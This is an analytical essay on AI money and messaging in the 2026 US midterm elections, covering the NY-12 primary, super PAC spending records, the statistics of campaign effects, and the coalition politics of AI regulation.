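Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district is in the middle of Manhattan and votes so heavily for Democrats that the primary winner was almost certain to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

Leading the Future first attacked the law itself. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an early ad argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The network soon switched to criticizing Bores over his old employer, the data company Palantir. City & State (2026) reports that Think Big, the network's arm for Democrats, put $326,000 into an ad saying he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from building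 and selling technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. His campaign called this false and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Think Big stood by the ad. Bores says he quit Palantir after it signed a deal to help with immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

Both sides were still running ads when the candidates debated in June. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a commercial break in which three of the five ads were about Bores. Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In one of the two ads supporting him, a robotic voice said it was the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had funded to destroy him. The other presented him as a champion of the working class. Public First had also run ads about his law, but by the end viewers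 were mostly hearing each side accuse the other of serving the rich.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of Public First's spending for him range from about $13 million to $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all his AI-focused supporters at $19 million. That includes more than $3 million from a super PAC set up by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who, according to Fortune (2026), has also invested in Anthropic.

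The AI groups spent heavily on no one else in the race. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Hochul, and campaigned on housing and affordability.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, beating Bores by about 5,000 votes. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* projected his win that night. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

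Bores said Leading the Future had tried to make people afraid to stand up to it and had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also thought it telling that Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Brad Carson of Public First called the result a "tactical defeat" in The Information.

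Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that neither side had got what it wanted. Leading the Future hadn't kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First couldn't say it had elected a champion.

The polls give the backlash theory only limited support. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported in March that Bores's attackers had spent $1.95 million and his supporters about $600,000. Public First's poll had him leading with 20 percent, but polls for Leading the Future and a rival candidate, George Conway, had him at 11 percent. If the lower figure was right, he had risen only from single digits to 11 percent after nearly $2 million of attacks. Most of his rise came later, when his supporters spent about $18 million more and his attackers about $6 million more. The supportive ads explain that rise at least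 as well as the attacks do. Still, Public First and Larsen might not have spent so much if Leading the Future hadn't attacked first.

Lasher also rose a long way, starting from 6 percent in Leading the Future's poll or 19 percent in Public First's. In Leading the Future's poll the four leading candidates had only 53 percent between them, so nearly half the voters had not settled on any of them. When that many people make up their minds, two candidates can easily gain 20 points, whether or not their ads are memorable.

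The race is even weaker evidence about messages than about money, because a voter who wanted AI regulated could choose either of the top two candidates. Lasher also used the populist message against Bores, telling the debate audience that Anthropic was spending money to elect Bores. The support that paid for Bores's ads therefore also gave his rivals an argument against him, and the result can't show whether the ads or the argument had the larger effect.

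Two Republicans in Utah who campaigned on AI or data centers had opposite results in primaries on the same day. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, campaigned against AI super PACs and tech oligarchs and won his state Senate primary. Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a proposed data center the central issue in her challenge to Representative Blake Moore, and lost. Moore hadn't opposed the project, but had said that communities should have a say over water and other resources.

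### The record in November

Committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to Gage. The pro-regulation side spent $44.4 million of that, about three dollars for every two spent by the industry side. Stan (2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two totals come from different trackers, which probably don't include the same committees.

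The table shows the main general-election results that Gage lists, which rely on Associated Press race calls and news reports.

| Committee | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas), and Representatives Juan Ciscomani (Arizona), Tom Barrett (Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin) and Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania) | All six lost |
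| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Husted, Aaron Flint (Montana), Jay Feely (Arizona), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) and Jimmy Gomez (California), the only Democrat | All five lost |
| Public First, Democrats | Backed Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans | Backed Senator Pete Ricketts (Nebraska), Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) | Ricketts won, four lost |
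| Leading the Future, competitive races | Backed Darline Graham (South Carolina), Flint and Buckhout | All three lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham for the Senate. The winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. The table undercounts its wins by one, because it also backed Jared Moskowitz, the Florida Democrat who beat Public First's candidate, Singer.

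Republicans lost 17 of the 18 races in the table in which they faced a Democrat or an independent. It made no difference whether Leading the Future or Public First helped the Republican or the populists attacked them. Public First's record is the clearest sign that party mattered more than the committees did. The network backed candidates from both parties for the same cause, and all four of its Democrats won but only one of its five Republicans did.

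Public First's Republican losses also look worse than they were. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent $960,000 on Marques during his primary. He won the nomination, then lost in a district whose new boundaries favored Republicans. A committee that wanted a friendly Republican nominee in Alabama got one, and if its spring ads had stopped running by November, his loss doesn't show that they failed to persuade voters.

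Three individual results matter most for the choice between messages. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills, won the seat Nancy Pelosi was leaving. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. San Francisco elects Democrats to Congress even in years when the party does badly, so Wiener didn't need a national swing. His win shows that a long record on catastrophic risk is no handicap there, but not whether the record won him votes.

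Abdul El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers for Michigan's Senate seat after calling superintelligence an existential crisis and proposing to ban it. Guardrails Alliance supported him, and a conservative pro-AI group spent about $1 million on Rogers. The result shows that a candidate can talk about extinction and still win a statewide race. But Democrats also won Senate races that night in Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, all of which usually vote more Republican than Michigan, and Fortune reported that Mississippi had elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years. A Democrat would probably have won Michigan that year with an ordinary message.

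In Montana, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 supporting Flint for the House, while Guardrails Alliance, which is on the other side of the AI regulation debate, opposed him. On the morning after the election, White still listed the race as too close to call, along with Feely's in Arizona and Gomez's in California. Slow counting may explain some of the delay, but if the final margins were small, Guardrails Alliance is more likely to have affected these results than Tomorrow Together is to have affected the result in Ohio. Its spending there was tiny compared with the more than $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent to help Husted.

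### How surprising is eleven out of eleven?

Gage puts the populists' record at 11 for 11 but warns readers to treat it with caution because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The record may overstate the ads' effect, depending on how many of the targets would have lost without them.

Suppose eight in ten Republicans in similar trouble would have lost anyway. If the races were independent, the chance that all eleven would lose would be 0.8 to the eleventh power, or about 9 percent. That is unusual, but statisticians customarily want a chance below 5 percent before they call a result significant.

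Eleven is also too high because Husted appears on both lists, so the populists had ten targets. One of them, Gomez, was a Democrat, whom a swing toward Democrats wouldn't hurt. The chance that all nine Republicans would lose is 13 percent. The table shows how quickly that chance changes with the assumption.

| Chance that each target would have lost without the ads | Chance that all eleven lose | Chance that all nine Republicans lose |
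|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 2% | 4% |
| 80% | 9% | 13% |
| 90% | 31% | 39% |
| 95% | 57% | 63% |

If each of these Republicans had a 95 percent chance of losing, the most likely outcome would be that they all lost, even if nobody had seen an ad. Their losses would have been strong evidence that something hurt them if each had started with an even chance of winning.

If all 40-odd flips came from the 55 races on the House Democrats' target list, nearly three quarters of the listed seats changed hands. Some flips probably came from elsewhere, which would lower the rate. But the populists made their picks in September and October, when polls already showed who was weakest. Buckhout was challenging a sitting Democrat, Don Davis, in the best Democratic year since at least 2018, so her chance of losing was probably well above 80 percent.

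Multiplying the chances also assumes that the races were independent, which they weren't, because a national swing affects all of them. Suppose that in September a forecaster thought a wave and an ordinary year equally likely, and gave each vulnerable Republican a 95 percent chance of losing in a wave and a 65 percent chance in an ordinary year. Each one's average chance of losing is still 80 percent, but the chance that all nine lose rises from 13 percent to 33 percent, because in a wave all nine usually lose. After the election we know that the wave came, so the 95 percent row applies.

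The sweep is still weak evidence in the populists' favor. Suppose their ads moved each race by one point, and forecasts of these races typically miss by about five points. A Republican with an 80 percent chance of losing would then have an 85 percent chance. The chance of all nine losing would be 23 percent, compared with 13 percent if the ads did nothing. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of the one-point effect at about 63 percent. Becoming much more confident would take many more races. A sweep in a wave year is even weaker evidence, because the ads could hardly have raised the odds of defeat.

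A group can build a flattering record by choosing its races, without persuading any voters. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Fairshake improved its record by supporting likely winners, and a group that opposes candidates can do the same by attacking likely losers. Tomorrow Together may have chosen vulnerable Republicans because ads are more likely to matter in close races, but the effect on its record is the same.

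The populists' count also includes only races that their own committees entered. It leaves out Nebraska, where Ricketts kept his seat after another critic of the industry attacked him. Including that race would make the count 11 out of 12. But cryptocurrency groups had spent $13.5 million against his opponent, Dan Osborn, so Ricketts's win doesn't show that the attack failed.

The same caution applies to claims on the industry side. The In These Times opinion piece *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* claims in its headline that the money hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Sam Altman made the milder claim in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A candidate can lose whether the money hurt, had no effect or helped too little, and Graham's loss in South Carolina could be any of the three.

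### A comparison that nobody has published

Democratic victories in 2026 can't by themselves show that anger over data centers helped the party win, though Chow (2026) argues that it did in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and many commentators agree. The fairest simple test would compare Democrats who ran against the AI industry with similar Democrats who didn't, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

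Tech Oversight Project has listed 136 races with ads attacking technology companies. To measure the ads' effect, a researcher would also need a list of races that looked the same in the summer but had no such ads. That list is harder to put together because campaigns spend most where races are close, so much of the comparison group would be safe seats, where candidates win or lose for reasons unrelated to AI. Even without a comparison group, the results of all 136 races would be more informative than the populists' eleven, if they included each candidate's odds from before the ads started.

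The group compares 2026 with 2018, when Democrats won 41 House seats by attacking health insurers and the Republicans who had helped them, and sees the same strategy working with a new target. But Democrats gained about 40 seats both times, in midterms under the same unpopular president, and only one of those campaigns was about technology. That fits the view that the target hardly matters, or that any target will do as long as voters already dislike it. The comparison therefore doesn't help a candidate choose between attacking data centers and attacking drug companies.

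### Separating the message from the tide

The easiest way to look for an effect of a campaign message is to compare each candidate's vote with what a typical Democrat would have received in the same district. Suppose the last Democrat in Ruth Calder's district got 47 percent, and the Democratic share in similar districts nearby rose 4 points in 2026. An average candidate would have got about 51 percent. If Calder got 52, she did one point better than expected, and her ads might be the reason.

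One such point means little by itself, because candidates routinely land a few points above or below the expected result, perhaps because of a famous name, a weak opponent or a scandal. Researchers have to average over many races. Shaw counted House Majority PAC's data center ads in at least nine districts. If candidates typically deviate from the expected result by about 3 points, the average for those nine districts would have to differ from the average for the other 46 on the Democrats' list by more than 2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Television ads rarely move a general election that much. With 50 candidates in each group, the threshold would fall to about 1.2 points.

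Michigan voters also chose other statewide officials, such as the attorney general, so El-Sayed's result can be compared with those of Democrats who faced the same partisan tide. If he ran well ahead of them, he appealed to people who otherwise voted Republican, and if he ran well behind, he put off people who otherwise voted Democratic. The reason could be his views on AI, health care or anything else, so a poll would have to ask the voters who split their tickets why they did it.

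Researchers can also compare votes on either side of a television market border. These borders often run through the middle of a congressional district, so people living a few miles apart can have the same candidates and similar utilities, while only those on one side may see the ads about data centers. But other ads also change at the border, and a campaign that buys time for one message has usually bought time for several, so a difference in votes is hard to attribute to any one message.

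Random assignment solves this, and committees could use it in 2028 with mail or streaming ads, which they can target by neighborhood. A committee that supports Calder could randomly assign precincts to get ads about AI, the same number of ads about the cost of living, or no ads. The precincts' votes would then show whether the AI ads worked better than the cost-of-living ads, which matters more to a campaign than whether they worked better than no ads.

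The test would need to be large. If precincts' swings vary by about 4 points around the district's average, only differences above about 1.1 points would be distinguishable from chance with 100 precincts in each group. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take around 1,000 precincts per group, far more than one district has, so a committee would have to run the same test in several districts at once. The committee could also add a fourth group that got a warning about loss of control, a message the 2026 campaigns hardly used.

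Super PACs have little reason to publish a test showing that their ads had no effect. In March the two AI networks gave Transformer polls of the same primary that differed by 9 points on Bores, and each poll supported its sponsor's account of the race. A test by an academic who wrote down the method in advance and had the right to publish any result would be more believable than one from either network.

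## Which message can hold a coalition of both parties together?

A test in a few thousand precincts could show which message wins votes, but passing a law to reduce catastrophic risk also requires allies who stay together after the election. Ruth Calder could win her seat by attacking AI companies and then find that no Republican will sponsor a bill with her.

A campaign for AI regulation would probably need some Republican support until January 2029. President Trump can veto any bill, and he has written that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. On the morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster.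 Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

### The camps and what they want

Safety advocates want to prevent mass death and loss of control over AI. They tend to favor independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip sales to rival countries, and some want to halt development. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute between advocates who want to persuade developers to stop and others who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead.

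Left populists object to who owns AI and who profits from it. Bernie Sanders leads them in Congress, and Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on data centers, protection for workers displaced by AI, and cooperation with China on safety. Some on the left reject the moratorium. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues for democratic oversight of AI development.

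Nationalist conservatives distrust Big Tech and want to keep American AI away from China. Their best-known voice is Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser. They also worry about family life. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged the president to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. This camp has many voters but little organization. Gage found no super PAC spending on its behalf in 2026. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a group that claims to speak for Trump's base, but sources in his administration disown it.

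AI ethics groups work on harms that automated systems already cause, such as a hiring program that marks women down. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the view of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit. The group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme claims about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI. Groups like this have influence but spent nothing on the election.

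Each message attracts some of these people and drives others away. The entries in the table are judgments based on what the camps have said and done.

| Message | Who joins | Who leaves or holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Safety advocates, Sanders and some other progressives | AI ethics groups, Republican leaders, Democrats who fear sounding extreme |
| Harm to children | Family and religious groups, senators of both parties | Civil liberties groups |
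| Power bills and data centers | Residents of both parties near proposed sites | Towns that want the investment, safety advocates who think it is the wrong target |
| Corporate power | Left populists, Bannon's followers | Business-friendly Democrats, Republicans allied with tech investors, groups that Anthropic funds |
| China and chips | Nationalist conservatives, many safety advocates | Left populists who prefer cooperation, chipmakers |

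Child safety messages lose the fewest supporters, partly because child safety rules would do little to restrict frontier developers' most dangerous work. Warnings about extinction lose people on the left who might seem natural allies. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make readers care less about present harms, but their experiments don't address Lennard's complaint, which is about what executives gain from the subject.

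Ethics groups and safety advocates may be moving closer together. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes signs that ethicists are starting to share safety concerns, and that safety advocates now worry about social problems they used to play down.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the institute had published 33 shared principles in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

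Sanders and Bannon both called for tougher curbs and blamed the industry's owners. Sanders told the companies' chief executives to stop funding super PACs, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home.

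A treaty and a complete cutoff are hard to combine, because a treaty needs Beijing's consent and a cutoff would leave Washington with less to offer in return. A negotiator might promise to relax the cutoff, but Bannon's supporters would probably call that a surrender. The members of Congress who spoke were also divided. The audience applauded Representative Greg Casar's call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, but Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, was unsure how the enthusiasm would turn into action.

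Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw the same breadth in November's ballot measures. Mills quotes him as saying that in the places that restricted data centers, "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans". That can be true even though 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community. If people vote as they answered the poll, a town that is 70 percent Democratic and 30 percent Republican rejects the data center by about 80 to 20, and a town with the reverse split rejects it by about 70 to 30, so a ban passes easily in both.

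People who agree about a data center won't necessarily agree about a federal regulator. In Engagious's dial tests, conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar distinction that September. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that on television he opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. The same week, the House was due to vote on a bill about who pays for the grid equipment that data centers need. Republican leaders could join a coalition on power bills without changing their position on loss of control of AI.

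A message about chip exports might bring the two parties closer together. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, recounts reports from November that the Trump administration had worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to parties that supplied the Chinese military. Conservatives who care most about China have reason to be angry about that, and safety advocates have wanted stricter export limits for years. But the message now requires criticizing Trump, which few Republican officials will do, and it doesn't address the concerns of Sanders's supporters about jobs or corporate power.

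### A committee for each party

Public First deals with these divisions by addressing Democrats and Republicans through separate super PACs. The two groups of voters don't need to agree, as long as the network has allies from both parties in Congress.

The best argument for this design is that an agency only one party wanted would probably face a hostile president within eight years. The White House changed parties in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with very few Republican votes, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop nearly all work. A president could idle an office that tests frontier models just as easily, and few voters would notice.

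The 2026 wave also made Republicans harder to win over. It removed many who held competitive seats and so had the most to gain from voting for popular rules. Those who remain mostly have safer seats and worry more about a primary challenger than about a Democrat. A committee with Republican staff and donors can help them in a primary, but an endorsement from a group that Democrats run would hurt them.

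The drawbacks are that four of the five Republicans the network backed in the general election lost, and that it spent money against the party that now controls Congress. Separate ads also don't build a public argument that voters of both parties share.

### Making Democrats the party against AI money

Gage says the populists aim to make AI money toxic and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. One attraction is that voters could then tell the candidates apart on AI. Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more to handle that issue, and parties usually campaign on the issues they own. If Democrats owned AI regulation, they would have a reason to keep talking about it.

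The plan also uses fear, which doesn't depend on agreement about AI. A Republican may refuse help from Leading the Future if he believes that accepting it will lose him his seat. Guardrails Alliance attacks some Democrats too, which makes the threat more credible and the group less partisan than the plan suggests.

Democratic strategists told Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, that the backlash against Big Tech was tailor-made for their party, though its leaders seemed reluctant to take it up. Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans would struggle to follow because, although many of them dislike coastal billionaires, turning against AI would break the alliance between Trump's base and the technology investors who joined it. The Republicans' difficulty helps Democrats at elections, but it is a problem for anyone trying to pass a law before 2029, because the same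 alliance keeps Republicans from voting for it.

Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group that Adam Kovacevich runs, disputes that the message works even for Democrats. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, summarizes a report by the group's Dave Vorland, who argues that the party's attacks on technology companies lost it working-class voters and young men. Vorland cites November 2025 polling by David Shor on net favorability, the share of people who like something minus the share who dislike it. Seven of the largest technology companies averaged +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. By those figures, it is safer for a candidate to attack Big Tech than a company whose products her voters use. The trade group has an interest in that conclusion. The poll also predates the summer's break-ins, and the seven companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

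A law passed by only one party can last. No Republican voted for the final Affordable Care Act in 2010, and Democrats lost 63 House seats that autumn. Republicans still failed to repeal the law in 2017, when repeal would have taken health insurance from millions of people. Safety testing has no such beneficiaries, because people don't notice the disasters it prevents, so it would have to rely on politicians to defend it.

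### Will AI go the way of climate change?

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, roughly three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Some Republican leaders had supported limiting emissions, including John McCain, who sponsored a bill to cap them in 2003 and promised a cap when he ran for president in 2008. By 2010, that position had become a liability in Republican primaries.

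Political scientists mostly think an issue becomes partisan when party leaders divide over it and voters follow. Edward Carmines and James Stimson, in *Issue Evolution* (1989), showed that party leaders divided over civil rights in the 1960s and voters followed later. Most people pay little attention to policy, so they gradually adopt the positions of their party's leaders. They also react to the other party's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that Republicans' doubts about climate change followed what Democratic leaders said in the news more closely than what their own leaders said. If AI works the same way, the populist plan could turn Republican voters against regulation simply by making Democrats regulation's most visible supporters.

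AI differs from climate in that many Republican voters already had their own reasons to distrust the industry, and prominent Republicans still disagree in public. As long as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley attack AI companies and Johnson defends them, Republican voters get no clear signal from their party. That protection against partisan sorting could disappear quickly, as McCain's example shows. Voters may already be sorting by party over data centers, where the gap between the parties reached 25 points in the exit poll. Polls on regulating AI found almost no gap in the winter and spring, but nobody has repeated those questions since the election.

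Populists can reply that President Trump made the issue partisan before they did. In March, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had already made clear where each faction stood. If so, Public First is spending money to protect a consensus that Trump can end with one post. But at the time of the midterms, most Republicans still opposed the data centers he had told them to welcome.

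### Should people who fear extinction accept blunt measures?

The coalition's members also argue about what they owe each other. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch, addressed the populist complaint to safety advocates in the *American Prospect* on November 25. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that people in a real crisis stop insisting on precision. He cites chemotherapy, which destroys hair and white blood cells along with the cancer, Russia's burning of its own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army, and firefighters who knock down part of a building to contain a fire. He argues that someone who believes AI could kill everyone should also accept measures that fall short of their ideal.

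A moratorium on data centers is an obvious test of whether advocates take their own risk estimates seriously. If an advocate puts the chance of extinction at one in ten but opposes a moratorium because it would make computing more expensive, Hauser would be right to doubt that she does.

Most safety advocates who oppose moratoria object instead that these bans wouldn't reduce the danger. Andy Masley, an effective altruist known for correcting false claims about data centers' use of water and energy, thinks that developers blocked in one county build in another. He estimates that dangerous capabilities come mostly from training at about a dozen sites, and he knew of no local ban that had stopped any of them. He also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked projects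 moved elsewhere.

Masley also worries that voters may regard a moratorium as the toughest possible position on AI, so a politician who supports one can claim to have dealt with the subject while ignoring frontier models. His other concern is that the backlash relies partly on false statistics. Safety advocates already ask people to believe something that sounds wild, and he thinks they will lose their credibility if they repeat claims about water that they know are wrong.

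He says he could be wrong, and that a national moratorium combined with strict export controls would change his mind. The midterms made something closer to that imaginable. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. Companies would find moratoria on that scale much harder to avoid by moving to the next county, although the moratoria might still miss the sites where companies train their most capable models.

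Others in the safety movement would join the local fights anyway. A commenter on *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a LessWrong post, argues that people oppose data centers because that is where they have the most power, and that they are doing better than the forum's own members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more broadly that the field may need a mass base to get what it wants, even if it has to give up some control over the story. Masley would welcome these people too, and wants safety advocates to talk to them and say openly where they disagree.

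Hauser's argument doesn't require advocates to lie about water, because they could openly support a moratorium for their own reason, that it slows AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether it would slow the dangerous part of AI development, and the comparisons to chemotherapy and Napoleon can't settle that.

### Anthropic's money

Populists see Anthropic's funding of Public First as a reason to distrust the network. themayadecline (2026), an adviser who ran Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now works with Guardrails Alliance, explained why to safety advocates on LessWrong in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*. The adviser argues that any law strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public, will oppose the laws that matter most. The adviser also calls a bill that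 Anthropic circulated earlier in the year "milquetoast" and suspects that the company's reputation as the good AI company is just branding.

Some writers on the left go further and doubt the warnings themselves. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. Persily, however, argued at the Newsweek discussion that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not an existential risk.

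In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends the warnings by pointing out that the companies' leaders gave them before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that companies didn't invent it. But themayadecline's argument would hold even if every executive at Anthropic sincerely feared AI, because shareholders can still punish a company for supporting a law that halts its main product.

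The practical argument for taking the money is that the campaign needed it. Public First's nonprofit passed $23.3 million to its two party super PACs. Without that sum, the pro-regulation side would have spent about $21 million instead of $44.4 million, while the industry side spent $27.9 million. Under Hauser's principle, populists who believe that AI companies are endangering humanity might also accept a tainted donation as one of the sacrifices a crisis demands. They can answer that this sacrifice would be self-defeating, since a movement that depends on Anthropic may drop whatever demands Anthropic dislikes.

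The two sides' funding already overlaps. Alex Bores, whom Janssen calls Leading the Future's most prominent victim, is a hero to opponents of AI money. Yet Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* found that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy safety advocates. At the end of 2025, a super PAC that ran early ads for him had only one funder, who worked at Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance itself takes money from AI-industry employees. The two sides might compromise by accepting donations from individuals but not from companies, though Public First would then lose its largest donor.

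### Democrats after the win

Democrats were arguing about AI before they won power in November 2026. That January, advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, that the heads of his new AI commission had deep ties to Big Tech (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). The Democrats' victory brought in members with even less in common. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) contrasts Adam Hamilton, who won in Kansas as a religious moderate, with Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan.

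Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI in more ways than the usual split between moderates and progressives. A Democratic insider described the situation to them as "various tribes warring in the dark". Progressives want moratoria and taxes to protect workers. Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as agreements in which a developer pays for local benefits, or pacing advanced AI instead of banning it. Another group would start with widely accepted measures, such as the disclosure rules that California and New York already have and limits on addictive features aimed at children. Members close to the safety movement want independent audits and tighter controls on chip exports. Many newcomers have no settled view.

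An alliance on one AI measure does not always extend to others. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez worked together on the state's data center moratorium, but Axios reported in August that they were only beginning to reconcile their approaches to the rest of AI policy. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) asks whether Democrats in Congress can use their mandate without repeating the mistakes they made with social media.

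Possible Democratic presidential candidates have been slow to take a position. In August, Sanders called on AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios asked nearly 20 potential contenders whether they agreed, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

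## Do wins on everyday concerns lead to safeguards against catastrophe?

Critics of everyday messages fear dilution, the loss of safeguards against catastrophic risk, but they use the word for three different failures.

In substitution, lawmakers pass a law against the harm the campaign was about and stop there. For example, Congress makes data centers pay for their own power lines, Calder votes for the bill, and the testing law proposed in her policy paper never gets a hearing.

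In a trade, the AI industry accepts rules on an everyday harm in exchange for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. For example, Calder gets a strict national age limit for companion chatbots, but the same bill overrides California's law on catastrophic risk.

Drift happens when the movement's own aims change to opposing data centers or AI as such. Calder's most active volunteers joined because of the data center outside town. When she asks them to support a law that would let companies release AI models that pass a test, they ask why she is helping the companies release anything.

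A trade does the most damage because it removes protections that existed before the campaign. After a substitution, California's law still stands and Calder can try again in the next Congress.

### Which laws would stop a runaway model?

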